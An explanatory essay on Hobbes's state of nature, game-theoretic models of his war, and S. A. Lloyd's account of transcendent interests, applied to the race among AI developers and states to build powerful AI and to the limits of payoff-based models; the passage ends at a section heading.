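# Ideological and Transcendent Interests as Sources of Conflict in AI Competition

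## Hobbes's war and the AI race as a game

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), an English philosopher, argued that people without a government end up at war with one another. His readers disagree about whether a model that counts only survival and gain can explain a fight over something people value above their own lives. The same question applies to the AI race, the competition to build very powerful AI first, in which each competitor can gain speed by giving up safety. The game theory that philosophers apply to Hobbes's war can also be used to describe this race, but some people in it profess aims beyond money or personal safety, such as a duty to speed up progress or to save humanity from extinction. S. A. Lloyd (1992), a Hobbes scholar, calls an interest that a person puts above bodily survival a *transcendent interest*. If such interests drive part of the AI race, models that count only survival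 and gain may be wrong about it, and the treaties, fines and subsidies that people design with those models in mind may fail.

### Hobbes's state of nature

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651 for readers who had just seen their government collapse. Over the previous ten years, civil war had led to the trial and execution of England's king, the abolition of the House of Lords and a republic that depended on Oliver Cromwell's army. In the closing chapter, *A Review, and Conclusion*, Hobbes said that "the disorders of the present time" had prompted the book and that its purpose was to show how protection and obedience depend on each other. He wanted to prevent another civil war, which he thought would be worse than almost any government.

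The argument starts from a thought experiment in *Leviathan*, where Hobbes asked what life would be like without a common authority able to settle disputes and enforce its decisions. Later writers call this condition the *state of nature*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* describes it as a state of "perfectly private judgment", in which each person decides for herself what she needs, what others owe her and what piety demands, and enforces her judgments where she can. Nobody is safe, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with the help of allies.

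Chapter 13 of *Leviathan* gives three causes of quarrel. *Competition* makes people attack for gain, because two of them want something they cannot both have. *Diffidence*, an old word for distrust, makes them attack for safety, because someone who expects an attack does better to strike first. *Glory* makes them attack for reputation, over slights as small as "a word, a smile, a different opinion". The resulting war need not involve constant fighting. Hobbes compared it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower.

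Hobbes doubted that the whole world had ever been in a state of war at once. But he thought that rulers were always in this state with one another, and that anyone could see what life without a common power would be like by watching a peaceful country fall into civil war.

Hobbes argued that people have reason to agree on peace because they fear death and want a comfortable life. But he thought agreement alone would not keep the peace. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, he wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and concluded that people must hand their power to a sovereign, either one person or one assembly, that can punish those who break the peace.

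Such passages have led to what Lloyd calls the *standard interpretation* of Hobbes. On this reading, people mainly have *narrowly prudential interests* in their own physical survival and comfortable living, so a government can secure obedience and order by credibly threatening them with death. Lloyd summed up this view as "governmental might plus citizen fright" in *Decriminalising Hobbes*, a conversation with Richard Marshall. She rejects it as a reading of Hobbes because he traced the civil war to religious duties for which people were ready to die.

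### The war as a game

In game theory, a game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and *payoffs*, which are numbers representing how each player ranks the possible outcomes. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own strategy. The game that matters most for Hobbes is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to explain it to psychologists.

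*The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan* (Piirimäe, 2006) gives this version of the game for two people in the state of nature. The first number in each cell is your ranking of the outcome and the second is the other person's, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst.

| | The other keeps the peace | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **You attack** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

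If the other person keeps the peace, you get 3 by doing the same and 4 by attacking. If the other person attacks, you get 1 by staying peaceful and 2 by fighting back. Attacking is better in both cases, so you don't need to guess what the other person will do. The other person reasons the same way, so you both attack and get 2 each, although peace would have given you 3 each. Promising beforehand to keep the peace doesn't help, since each of you does better by breaking the promise.

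If the numbers are treated as amounts and not just as a ranking, a sovereign can change the game by taking 2 from anyone who attacks. Attacking a peaceful neighbour then brings 2, against 3 for peace, and fighting an aggressor brings 0, against 1. Peace is now the better choice whatever the neighbour does. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, because attacking never gains more than 1 over peace in this table. On this reading, the sovereign changes the payoffs by punishment and doesn't need to make anyone kinder or wiser. But the penalty has to exceed what the person herself thinks she would gain by attacking. If attacking is worth 50 more to her than peace, a penalty of 2 won't change her choice.

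The three philosophers who did most to establish this way of reading Hobbes disagreed about the game. Schaefer and Sohn (2021) review their work in *Unravelling into war*. In 1969, David Gauthier treated the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma played once and compared it to the problem of international disarmament. In the 1980s, Gregory Kavka modelled repeated encounters, in which people could benefit from a reputation for keeping the peace. But if everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to keep the peace in that round, hence nobody has a reason to in the round before, and so on back to the start. If there is no known last round, patient players can sustain peace, but they can also sustain many other patterns, and the model no longer predicts war. Jean Hampton answered that some people are too short-sighted to see that the game will go on. Schaefer and Sohn object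 that war then depends on fools, whereas Hobbes thought that sensible people had good reason to strike first.

The deeper dispute is over the payoffs, and whether everyone would rather conquer a peaceful neighbour than live beside him. Hobbes wrote of people who would be glad to live within modest bounds. They rank peace above conquest, which swaps the top two outcomes and makes the game an *assurance game*. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) explains that players in such a game have reason to cooperate, because it may bring the best outcome, and reason not to, because being the only one to cooperate brings the worst. Schaefer and Sohn build a model in which doubt about other people's intentions is enough to destroy trust and produce war, even when few or no people are conquerors by nature.

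Piirimäe takes a different route and puts glory into the arithmetic. In his assurance game mutual peace is worth 4 to each side and mutual war 2, while an attack on a peaceful neighbour brings the attacker 3 and leaves the victim with 1. He then supposes, with a formula from the political theorist Michael Taylor, that people also care about being ahead:

utility = α × (own payoff − other's payoff) + (1 − α) × own payoff

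Here α is the weight that a person gives to the difference. At α = 0.5, peace is worth 2 to each side and mutual war is worth 1, while a one-sided attack is worth 2.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. Each side now does best by attacking, whatever the other does, so the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma. This happens whenever α is above one third. Piirimäe admits that comparing one person's utility with another's goes beyond standard game theory, but the example shows how a motive other than gain can lead to war where peace was achievable.

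He also argues that the fear of death alone cannot explain Hobbes's war. People who wanted only to stay alive would have no reason to attack for gain or glory, so nobody would have reason to fear them, and the state of nature would be peaceful. This doesn't yet vindicate Lloyd, since the other motive needed for war could be greed.

### From Hobbes's war to the AI race

Philosophers have applied the Hobbesian game to weapons before. Kavka used Hobbes to refine the theory of nuclear deterrence. Lloyd told Marshall that Kavka liked to say her reading of Hobbes was probably the historically accurate one, but that his was more applicable to current events.

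The same game can describe two AI developers or two governments. Keeping the peace becomes taking the time that safety requires, and attacking becomes going at full speed. Each side would most like to be the only one going at full speed, because it would then have the technology and the power that comes with it. Its second choice is for both to take care, its third is a race in which both cut corners, and its last is to be careful and lose. With that ranking, the numbers in the table above apply unchanged, and both sides race even though both would prefer mutual care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman have a fuller model, in which teams choose how much caution to give up. Hobbes's causes of quarrel also apply, since a lead brings money and power, each side fears what the other would do with a lead, and being first brings prestige.

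Companies in a single country have a sovereign, a government that could fine or close those that cut corners, so an enforcer is at least possible for them. Rival great powers have no sovereign above them. Hobbes pictured rulers as gladiators, weapons pointed and eyes fixed on one another, and in chapter 17 he added that kingdoms try to weaken their neighbours on any pretence of danger. He thought this less bad than a war among individuals, because rulers who guard their frontiers protect their subjects' industry. That reassurance is weaker for AI if an accident with a very powerful system could harm every ruler's subjects at once.

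The lack of an enforcer leads to a race only when the players rank the outcomes in the required order, so it matters what AI developers believe and want. Some readers of Hobbes instead take the lack of an enforcer to be nearly the whole explanation. E-International Relations' *The Enduring Importance of Hobbes in the Study of IR* presents his account as a structural one, in which prior dispositions matter little and even a group of ethical people would soon turn into "a gang of brutes". If that is right, the convictions of AI developers matter little too. But those convictions can change any step in the ranking. A developer who expects careless AI to kill everyone, whoever builds it, may prefer losing to racing. One who regards delay itself as a wrong may not prefer mutual care to a mutual race.

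Three families of conviction come up again and again among them:

- *Accelerationist* convictions hold that AI progress is a duty or a cosmic good.
- *Safety-driven* convictions hold that preventing an AI catastrophe overrides other aims.
- *Civilizational* convictions hold that one's own nation or way of life must win.

It is unclear whether any of these is a transcendent interest in Lloyd's sense, because a person may sincerely hold such a view without risking much for it.

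### What a payoff is, and three claims about it

Payoffs in game theory show how an actor ranks outcomes, not how much money the actor gains, so they can reflect convictions as well as any other motive. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2010) illustrates this with the original two prisoners. One may hate the other so much that she will accept time in jail to see him there too, or love him enough to do anything to see him go free, or the two may share a religion or a political struggle. The theory requires only that each prisoner has a complete and consistent ranking of the outcomes, in whatever order, and chooses by it.

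Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, agrees that someone full of hatred can be as rational, in this sense, as someone who calmly pursues her own good. But he says that applying game theory to Hobbes's people would be "problematic and perhaps misleading" if unconditional duties restricted what they could do. He isn't much troubled by this exception, because he thinks that few scholars find such duties in Hobbes and that their reading has serious problems. The exception is more troubling for the AI race, where people sometimes say they must or must never do certain things, whatever the consequences.

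Three different complaints about payoff-based models are easy to confuse. The first is that payoffs cannot represent convictions, because a duty cannot be ranked numerically. The second is that models whose payoffs count only survival and gain mispredict what committed people do. The third, about policy, is that threats and payments, the sovereign's tools in the table above, fail as remedies when people act on conviction.

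Whether a payoff can represent a person's motives, whether a model that assumes she mainly wants survival or profit predicts her behaviour, and whether threats can move her are separate questions. A believer may prefer death to renouncing her faith. A payoff that ranks faithful death above life as an apostate seems to represent her well enough, but a modeller who assumed that she wanted above all to live would predict her behaviour wrongly. Threatening to kill her would fail, though threatening to close her church might succeed. A company founder, by contrast, may talk of destiny but behave exactly as a profit-seeker would. The narrow model then predicts his behaviour well, whatever his motives, and a large enough fine will probably work.

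Arguments over ideology and game theory often go wrong over whether game theory can explain zealots, people who don't act to survive or to get rich. Critics say it can't, and defenders answer that the modeller only has to write the zealotry into the payoffs. Both may be right, but once the payoffs can include anything, the model predicts nothing until somebody has found out what the players want and how much of everything else they would give up to get it.

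## S. A. Lloyd's reading: interests that override the fear of death

Lloyd has written two books about what the people in Hobbes's war wanted and what they would give up to get it, *Ideals as Interests in Hobbes's Leviathan* (1992) and *Morality in the Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes* (2009). The earlier book opens with Christian martyrs, Buddhist monks in Vietnam and other people who embraced death because they thought it would help their cause. *La interpretación de Sharon Ann Lloyd de la teoría política* (Plata Pineda, 2015) quotes this passage, in which Lloyd says that Hobbes knew about such people and worried about them because he believed that interests like theirs often cause civil wars. Ratio Juris notes in *The Moral & Political Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes* (2010), part of a blog series on her work, that she considers him the first philosopher to analyse this kind of disorder systematically.

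### The four interests

Hobbes had no name for these interests. Venezia, in *Lloyd's Orthodoxy*, quotes Lloyd's list of the four basic kinds of interest that she finds in Hobbes's people:

- *Narrowly prudential* interests are the ones in survival and comfort that the standard interpretation relies on.
- *Moral* interests are interests in fulfilling natural duties and moral obligations.
- *Religious* interests are interests in fulfilling duties to God.
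- *Special prudential* interests are interests in achieving salvation.

Moral, religious and special prudential interests can each be transcendent. Lloyd adds that an interest in a loved one's welfare might be too.

An interest is transcendent if a person ranks it above their own life, whatever its subject. A churchgoer who would convert at sword point has a religious interest but not a transcendent one. Risking death is also weak evidence of a transcendent interest, since fishermen risk their lives for wages they don't value above their lives. Lloyd adds the condition that members of violent religious movements can accept death as long as they think their actions contribute substantially to their ends. Someone who wants to abolish bishops may therefore stay at home if the rebellion looks hopeless. But the condition matters little for a believer ordered to deny Christ, because she fulfils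 her duty by refusing, whether or not her death changes anything.

Such interests are also common. In an interview with Marshall, Lloyd says the people who may act on them include ordinary volunteers for military service, parents protecting their children and proud people defending their reputations. Most of these people threaten nobody, and a government is safer when its citizens would die for it. The danger comes when people's transcendent interests clash with each other or with the law.

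### Why force is not enough

The main argument of the 1992 book has five steps:

1. People act on the interests that they think they have.
2. Some people rank a moral duty, a duty to God or their salvation above their lives.
3. If such a person believes that obeying the government would betray that interest, the threat of death doesn't give her sufficient reason to obey.
4. Such people are numerous or influential enough to bring a government down.
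5. So force alone cannot keep order.

The first step requires Hobbes to begin with the interests people claim, even if he thinks they are mistaken about them. A false belief in hell will move someone as strongly as a true one. Lloyd calls a reason "sufficient" when the person herself sees it as not overridden by contrary reasons. Plata Pineda (2016), in *La interpretación de Lloyd del principio de obligación política de Thomas Hobbes*, gives the example of a man who would gain by deceiving his neighbour. The gain is a reason to deceive him, but it isn't sufficient if the man has a moral reason against deceit that matters more to him.

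In the third step, the believer compares execution with eternal torment or the betrayal of God. Lloyd told Marshall that no sovereign has "a big enough stick" to outweigh either. She also attributes to Hobbes the view that threats cannot change a belief once someone holds it, so a frightened subject may say she has changed her mind but will still believe what she did before. In the 2009 book, Lloyd calls transcendent interests "non-negotiable" and argues that they violate continuity, the axiom of expected utility theory that some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is as good as a middling one.

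The argument depends heavily on its fourth step. Lloyd's Hobbes wants most people to obey most of the time, and he can tolerate holdouts he fails to persuade if they are too few to matter. But supporters of the standard interpretation can say the same about fanatics. If only one person in ten thousand put God above her life, a government could rely on fear to govern everyone else and use the police to deal with her. So the argument needs evidence that transcendent interests do bring governments down.

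Lloyd has another argument against relying on force, based on a question in *Behemoth*, Hobbes's history of the Civil War. If people don't know their duty, an army might force them to obey the laws, "but what shall force the army?" In a passage that Plata Pineda quotes, she says that a government cannot coerce general obedience, because its power to coerce depends on fairly general obedience. This would be just as true of an army of atheists, and it doesn't refute the standard interpretation by itself, since each soldier may obey because he expects the others to punish him if he doesn't. But soldiers lose that expectation if many of them decide at the same time that their orders are sinful. A conviction can therefore make threats useless without spreading through a whole country, if it reaches the people who would have to carry them out.

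Lloyd thinks the standard interpretation also gets Hobbes's problem wrong. Its supporters concentrate on how people in a state of nature could set up a government. She thinks he was at least as concerned with how to maintain one, since civil war happens to people who already have a sovereign. If scarcity had caused the war, more resources would end it, and if people fought because they couldn't trust each other's promises, guarantees would be enough. But a dispute about what God requires can continue even when people have enough resources and reliable guarantees.

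### The reciprocity argument of 2009

In 1992, Lloyd believed that Hobbes had no proper moral theory, and she treated his politics as independent of one. She later changed her mind, and her 2009 book credits him with what she calls the reciprocity theorem: "to do what one condemns in another is contrary to reason". The philosopher Matthew Noah Smith, in a review also titled *Morality in the Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes*, restates the theorem to mean that a reason for which you intend to act counts as a reason for you only if, being perfectly consistent, you wouldn't blame anyone else for doing the same thing for the same reason.

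Lloyd applies the theorem to a ruler who wants to invade his neighbour to spread the one true religion. He would have to accept the same justification from the neighbour, who also thinks his own religion is the true one. But he would blame the neighbour for invading on those grounds, so he has no reason to invade. The theorem also supports obedience to a sovereign. People demand that others submit their disputes to a judge rather than act on their private opinions, so they must be ready to submit too.

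For someone with a transcendent interest, this argument differs from a threat because it starts from her own judgments about right and wrong, so she can't dismiss it as an appeal to cowardice or comfort. But it doesn't constrain a consistent zealot. Lloyd grants that if two believers are each content to let the other act on his own view of the true religion, the theorem allows both to keep trying to impose their faith. Smith raises a similar problem with a person who loves chaos, offers this as her reason for not seeking peace, and would gladly accept the same reason from everyone else. He uses Lloyd's materials to construct, but doesn't endorse, the answer that all action requires some power and chaos destroys power, so nobody can coherently act for the sake of chaos. Most religious warriors do blame their enemies, though, so the theorem would apply to most of them, whether or not they would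 accept it.

### What *Leviathan* supports

Lloyd's simplest evidence is that about half of *Leviathan* is about religion. Hobbes wrote more about Christianity in each version of his political theory, which would be odd if he thought fear of the sovereign was enough to make Christians obey. The Victorian critic Leslie Stephen thought the theory would be clearer without the theology, but Lloyd thinks a reading that makes half the book dispensable is probably wrong. The length of the religious chapters doesn't show what Hobbes meant them to do, however, and scholars disagree about that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Lloyd co-wrote. Some believe he was trying to reconcile Christians to absolute government, and others that he was slyly undermining their faith. On either reading, he must have thought religious belief could threaten a state, but only on the first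 does he take his readers' religious interests as they are.

Hobbes was more explicit in chapter 38, where he argued that no commonwealth can stand if anyone except the sovereign can give "greater rewards than life" and inflict "greater punishments than death". He added that eternal life is a greater reward than the present life, and eternal torment a greater punishment than natural death. A subject who believes that her church controls the way to heaven therefore has a second master, who can promise and threaten more than the king can. This is very hard to reconcile with the view that Hobbes thought the threat of execution could always secure obedience. In chapter 42, he also reassured Christians that when a sovereign forces a subject to do something he doesn't inwardly agree with, "that action is not his, but his sovereign's". Hobbes would have had little need to say so if the fear of death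 always made subjects obey, even when they feared for their souls.

Other passages are about honour. In chapter 15, Hobbes said that most men would rather risk their lives than go without revenge. Lloyd also cites his story of a town where young women were hanging themselves, out of what she calls a romantic notion. The elders decreed that they would strip the body of any woman who did so and display it in public, and the suicides stopped. As Lloyd says, the women cared more for their honour than for their lives. But the elders stopped them by threatening a penalty worse than death, without having to change their ideas about honour. So the story supports her claim about motives better than her claim about coercion.

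Hobbes seems to take the other side in chapter 14, where he asks what could make people keep their promises. One possibility is pride in not needing to break them, but he thinks this is too rare to depend on and concludes that "the passion to be reckoned upon is fear". Taken alone, this sentence is nearly the standard interpretation. But Hobbes then says that people fear two things, invisible spirits and the people they would wrong. The spirits have more power, but the fear of other people is "commonly the greater fear".

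Both sides can use this passage. Hobbes includes the fear of God in the fear on which a ruler can reckon, and his word "commonly" leaves room for exceptions. The temptations he mentions here are avarice, ambition and lust, so he is thinking of people who would break a promise for gain or pleasure, not people who believe keeping it would be a sin. A ruler could rely on the fear of punishment to restrain the greedy and still lose control of the devout. But Lloyd told Marshall that fears of dishonour or damnation "routinely" override the natural fear of violent death. This goes further than chapter 14 allows, because Hobbes thought that when the fear of God and the fear of other people conflict, the fear of other people is usually stronger.

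### Salvation as self-interest

Chapter 38 is the text that best supports Lloyd's reading, but it also raises a difficulty, because a person who obeys God to get to heaven and avoid hell seems to be looking after herself, only over a longer period. The philosopher Stephen Darwall made this objection in a 1994 review of Lloyd's first book, which Plata Pineda quotes. Hobbes was a materialist, and he thought of eternal life as bodily life, which God will give to the faithful when Christ returns. His hell is physical too, and its fires burn for ever because the damned go on having children there, who supply new bodies. Darwall concludes that physical survival, properly understood, includes the life to come. On this view, a martyr who gives up perhaps thirty years on earth for a life without end still seems to put her survival first.

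Lloyd can accept much of this. She herself calls the interest in salvation a special *prudential* interest, and her definition of a transcendent interest compares it only with survival and comfort in this life. That comparison is what matters to a ruler, because he can threaten only this life, and his threats are equally useless whether the martyr is selfish or selfless.

The objection does more damage to Lloyd's picture of human nature. If all religious conflict came from a wish to live for ever, Hobbes's people could still be egoists with unusual beliefs about the afterlife, and someone who stopped believing in hell would fear execution again. Lloyd's reading therefore requires that some people would die for duty, justice or honour without expecting a reward. The young women in Hobbes's story appear to be such people, and so do men who risk death for revenge. But Hobbes's clearest statements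 about rewards and punishments greater than this life concern salvation. The textual case is strong for special prudential interests, fairly good for honour, and weaker for moral and religious duty valued for its own sake.

### *Behemoth* and the Civil War

Lloyd's main case is the English Civil War as Hobbes describes it in *Behemoth*. He wrote it in the 1660s as four dialogues between A, who remembers the war, and B, a younger man who asks him questions. It came out in 1679. Lloyd argues that it shows the theory of *Leviathan* at work on a real collapse, and that scarcity, competition and the fear of violent death, the causes that standard interpreters take from chapter 13, do not appear as causes of the war. Near the beginning, A lists the people who turned the country against the king:

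| Who | What Hobbes says about them |
|---|---|
| Presbyterian ministers | They claimed a right from God to govern their parishes and, through their assembly, the nation |
| Catholics | They still believed that the Pope ought to govern the English |
| Independents, Anabaptists and other sects | They wanted liberty in religion |
| Gentlemen who had read Greek and Roman authors | They had learned to call popular government liberty and monarchy tyranny |
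| London and other trading towns | They expected a change of government to make them as rich as the Dutch |
| Men who had wasted their fortunes or could not find honest work | They hoped to live off a war |
| The people in general | They did not know their duty and thought nobody could take their money without their consent |

The ministers, the Catholics, the sects and the admirers of Rome all had causes that a person might die for. In a passage that Venezia quotes, Lloyd says that the merchants were the only major group behind the collapse that didn't act from a transcendent interest. They acted from "a misguided calculation of self-interest". They had watched the Dutch get rich after revolting against Spain and thought that a revolt would make them rich too. The standard interpretation fits people like this well, since a heavy fine or a better forecast could have changed their minds.

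But others besides the merchants were exceptions too. The men who hoped to live off the war wanted wages and plunder, and most of the public, according to A, wanted to keep their money. A says very few of the common people cared much for either cause and they "would have taken any side for pay or plunder". The king had little money, while his enemies could draw on London's wealth. Hobbes seems to have thought that a richer king could have hired enough soldiers, whatever the preachers said. Lloyd's claim is about the groups that *started* the collapse, so the hired soldiers don't contradict it. But they do show that ordinary self-interest played a larger part in the war, and might have played a larger part in preventing it, than her emphasis suggests.

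The preachers are also a difficult case for Lloyd. Hobbes blamed them more than anyone, and thought they "preached up the rebellion" because they wanted to govern. Lloyd also describes the leaders of the sects as ambitious, and says they manipulated mistaken ideas of religious duty to make ordinary people support the revolt. So the people who did most to spread a transcendent interest may not have had one. But their ambition would have failed if their congregations hadn't believed them. In this account, the preachers wanted power and many of their followers wanted to obey God, while London provided the money and a good part of the army fought for pay. A model that counted only survival and gain could explain the money and the hired soldiers, but not why so many people had come to believe they could lawfully fight their king.

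Lloyd thinks people held that belief because they disagreed about whom to trust about religion. The universities had trained a clergy that claimed expert knowledge of Christian duty, and once people could read the Bible in English and interpret it for themselves, the sects multiplied. Her account is close to Arash Abizadeh's rival reading, which traces Hobbes's war to disagreement, but she thinks disagreement was so destructive because it concerned interests that people put above their lives.

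*Behemoth* also shows what Hobbes thought force could do. B fears that the Presbyterians' doctrine is so firmly rooted that the country will never recover. When A recommends that the king build up his treasury, B suspects a plan to raise an army and destroy the Presbyterians. A calls such a plan "horrible, unchristian, and inhuman". He wants the army to be strong enough to take away the king's enemies' hope of success while the king reforms the universities. Plata Pineda reports that Lloyd takes this to show that Hobbes wanted education as well as force, because no military victory would last if the doctrines survived. A's proposal also fits the condition in her account of transcendent interests, since the army would deter zealots by making their rebellion hopeless rather than by making them fear death. People who are willing to die for a result may not be willing to die when they have no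 hope of achieving it.

Elsewhere in the dialogues, one speaker asks whether it wouldn't have been better to kill the seditious ministers, perhaps a thousand of them, before they had preached, since the war killed about a hundred thousand people. He admits that this would have been a great massacre. But it would have worked even if the ministers didn't fear death. If Lloyd is right, Hobbes denied that *threats of death* can control people with transcendent interests. He didn't deny that a ruler can defeat, disarm or kill them.

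### Kavka's fanatics

Standard interpreters of Hobbes knew that some people care about something more than their lives. Kavka, one of the main targets of Lloyd's criticism, discussed religious fanatics in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), and Venezia notes that he described their actions much as Lloyd does, though without her terminology. Kavka thought that self-interest predominates in most people most of the time, which leaves room for exceptions. He also argued, as Lloyd does, that several kinds of reason support obedience.

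Kavka treated such people as an exception to the theory, whereas Lloyd thinks the theory was meant to solve the problem they posed. How much they matter depends on what they can do. The police can deal with a lone assassin who doesn't fear death, but a preacher who can persuade ten thousand people that obedience will damn them is a problem for the state, even if he is a coward. *Behemoth* supports Lloyd, because Hobbes thought a fairly small number of ministers had brought down a kingdom. It also supports Kavka, because many of those who fought would have fought for either side. Kavka gave Lloyd's 1992 book a generous endorsement and called her argument for her interpretation "very plausible".

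### Weighing reasons or obeying a command

In his review, Darwall also said that Lloyd had supplemented the standard interpretation without replacing it, a charge Luciano Venezia develops. In the standard interpretation, the sovereign's threat makes a subject's reasons to obey outweigh her reasons not to. Lloyd's subject also weighs her reasons, but she has more kinds of them, and one kind always outweighs survival and comfort. Still, someone who obeys because God requires it and someone who obeys because he is afraid of prison are both doing what their own interests recommend, all things considered. Venezia concludes that Lloyd's account is as "orthodox" as those of Gauthier, Hampton and Kavka.

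His alternative starts from Hobbes's distinction between command and counsel. Someone who gives counsel offers reasons based on how the listener would benefit. Someone who gives a command says "do this", in Hobbes's words, "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it". Hobbes wrote that law is command and not counsel. Venezia explains the difference using the work of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Ordinary, or first-order, reasons are considerations for or against doing something. An *exclusionary* reason is a reason not to act on some of them. For example, if you haven't slept, you may refuse to decide on a business deal tonight, even though it looks good to you, because your tiredness is a reason not to act on your own judgment. An authoritative command gives you a reason to do as it says and also excludes some of your reasons for doing otherwise.

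Suppose a subject's reasons for withholding a tax have a weight of 3 and her reasons for paying it have a weight of 2. In the standard interpretation, a penalty of 2 reduces the case for withholding to 1, so she pays. In Lloyd's version, she may believe that God requires her to pay, in which case she pays no matter how much she would save by withholding. In Venezia's, the law excludes her reasons for withholding from consideration, so it is rational for her to pay even though she would have kept the money if she had weighed her own reasons. Venezia thinks this makes obedience more dependable, because under a system of threats subjects have more reason to disobey than to obey whenever the penalty is too small.

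Lloyd's account includes some elements of such a view. She thinks that people leave the state of nature by giving up private judgment, and she describes the sovereign as an arbiter. Venezia replies that she never explains how an arbiter's decision enters into a subject's reasoning, and that her subjects will still disobey when doing so serves their interests, in the broad sense. The Argentine philosopher Andrés Rosler, whom Plata Pineda discusses, makes a related criticism. He argues that in the state of nature nobody has yet settled what each person may claim, so the problem isn't simply that people lack a motive to do what they know to be right. Even perfectly moral and religious people could end up in conflict there, and teaching them better values wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

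Venezia is right about the structure of Lloyd's argument, but his alternative has problems too. He admits it is unclear whether Hobbes's psychology allows for authoritative reasons. Hobbes also let subjects resist the sovereign to protect their lives, and seemingly in some cases their families or honour, so the law can't exclude all their private reasons. Plata Pineda objects that Venezia doesn't explain how obedience would last. Lloyd's answer is instruction that addresses people's beliefs, particularly redescription, which means showing people that their deepest commitments, properly understood, require peace.

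The Civil War raises a further difficulty for Venezia. A devout Presbyterian could treat God's commands exactly as Venezia wants subjects to treat the king's. She didn't need to weigh her duty to God against her safety, because the command had already excluded her safety from consideration. The two sides disagreed about *whose* command had this effect, and an account of authority doesn't settle which authority a believer should accept. Lloyd at least asks what could persuade her to accept the king's authority.

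Venezia's criticism therefore doesn't undermine the political part of Lloyd's reading. Hobbes did think that some people fear damnation or dishonour more than death, and that a government which threatens them only with death may fail. Lloyd's broader claims are less secure. *Behemoth* has too many paid soldiers and ambitious preachers for transcendent interests to explain the whole war, and the elders in Hobbes's story coerced people who didn't care about their lives by finding something they did care about. Her claim to have broken with the standard interpretation looks weakest, but a game theorist may welcome that, because if Lloyd's zealots weigh their reasons like everyone else, payoffs may be able to represent them. Someone who refuses to weigh her duty against anything, the exception that Eggers allowed for, would be harder to model.

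## What a payoff can and cannot represent

Lloyd claims, as Venezia reports in a footnote, that transcendent interests violate continuity. This is the most exact version of the objection that payoffs cannot represent convictions. If Lloyd is right, no ordinary payoff can represent a person's duty to God when outcomes are uncertain. But she doesn't need so strong a claim to show that threats of death fail.

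### Continuity and the price of faith

If payoffs only need to rank outcomes, you can put the outcomes in order and number them. To measure *how much* better one outcome is than another, decision theorists ask about gambles. They assign 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best, then consider a gamble between the two. The payoff of a middling outcome is the probability of the best outcome at which a person would be just as happy with the gamble as with the middling outcome for certain. Continuity is the assumption that such a probability always exists. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists it among five axioms that a person must satisfy to count as maximizing expected utility. Another is transitivity, which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

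For example, a king may order a believer to renounce her faith. Three outcomes matter to her, and the last column gives her payoff for each if her faith is worth 1,000 to her and her life is worth 1.

| Outcome | Faith | Life | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the faith and live | 1 | 1 | 1,001 |
| B: keep the faith and die | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| C: abandon the faith and live | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A gamble that brings A with probability p and C otherwise is worth 1,001p + (1 − p), or 1,000p + 1. This equals 1,000, the payoff of B, when p = 0.999. So to escape certain death, she would accept a risk of up to one in a thousand of abandoning her faith, and continuity holds.

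Suppose that she gives her faith lexical priority, so that any gain in faith, however small, beats every gain in anything else. Many philosophers have endorsed such rankings. Knutsson (2016) gives as examples the views that virtue is better than any amount of pleasure and that torture is worse than any amount of mild discomfort. Our believer first compares her chances of keeping the faith, and considers her life only to break a tie. She prefers B to the gamble at p = 0.999, and still does at p = 0.999999. At p = 1 the gamble is simply A, which she prefers to B. No value of p makes her indifferent between the gamble and B, so continuity fails. Her ranking is still coherent, because it is complete and has no cycles.

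Giving faith an infinite payoff instead would misrepresent the believer's preferences. Infinity plus 1 is still infinity, so A and B would have the same payoff and she wouldn't care whether she lived. A one-in-ten chance of infinity is also infinite, so she would be as content with that chance of keeping her faith as with certainty. Pascal's wager, the argument that one should bet on God's existence, uses a similar payoff. In Hájek's table of the wager, betting on God brings infinite utility if God exists, and every other outcome has finite utility. Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's wager revisited*, argues that infinite utility is incompatible with the standard axioms of decision theory and advises defenders of the wager to use a finite utility.

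Lloyd could take the same advice and keep her conclusion about force. A credible threat of execution removes A, so the believer must choose between B, worth 1,000, and C, worth 1, and the threat fails. More generally, if her faith is worth w and her life 1, then B is worth w and C is worth 1, so the threat would fail whenever w is greater than 1. The probability that continuity requires is 1 − 1/w. At w = 2, she would accept an even chance of abandoning her faith to escape certain death, but the king still couldn't make her renounce it by threatening to kill her. Coercion therefore fails because she ranks B above C, whether or not continuity holds, and Lloyd's definition of a transcendent interest includes only this ranking.

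Strict lexical priority also fits badly with Lloyd's condition that members of violent religious movements must expect to contribute *substantially* to their cause. If they gave the cause lexical priority, a one-in-a-billion chance of helping it would be enough. People who require a substantial contribution seem to weigh the cause against their lives, even if they value the cause very highly.

A large weight and lexical priority lead to different choices when enough is at stake on the other side. Suppose the king threatens the believer's whole congregation, and she values each of their lives as much as her own. With a weight of 1,000, she would give in once more than 1,000 lives were threatened, whereas with lexical priority she never would. Experiments on trade-offs can test whether committed people give in when the stakes are high enough. But no experiment could distinguish lexical priority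 from a weight of a billion by offering her gambles, since she would have to respond to a risk of one in a billion. This may be why the forum post *VNM expected utility theory* calls continuity the theory's biggest shortcoming as an account of how people ought to choose, but adds that the axiom isn't very limiting.

### What game theory keeps and loses

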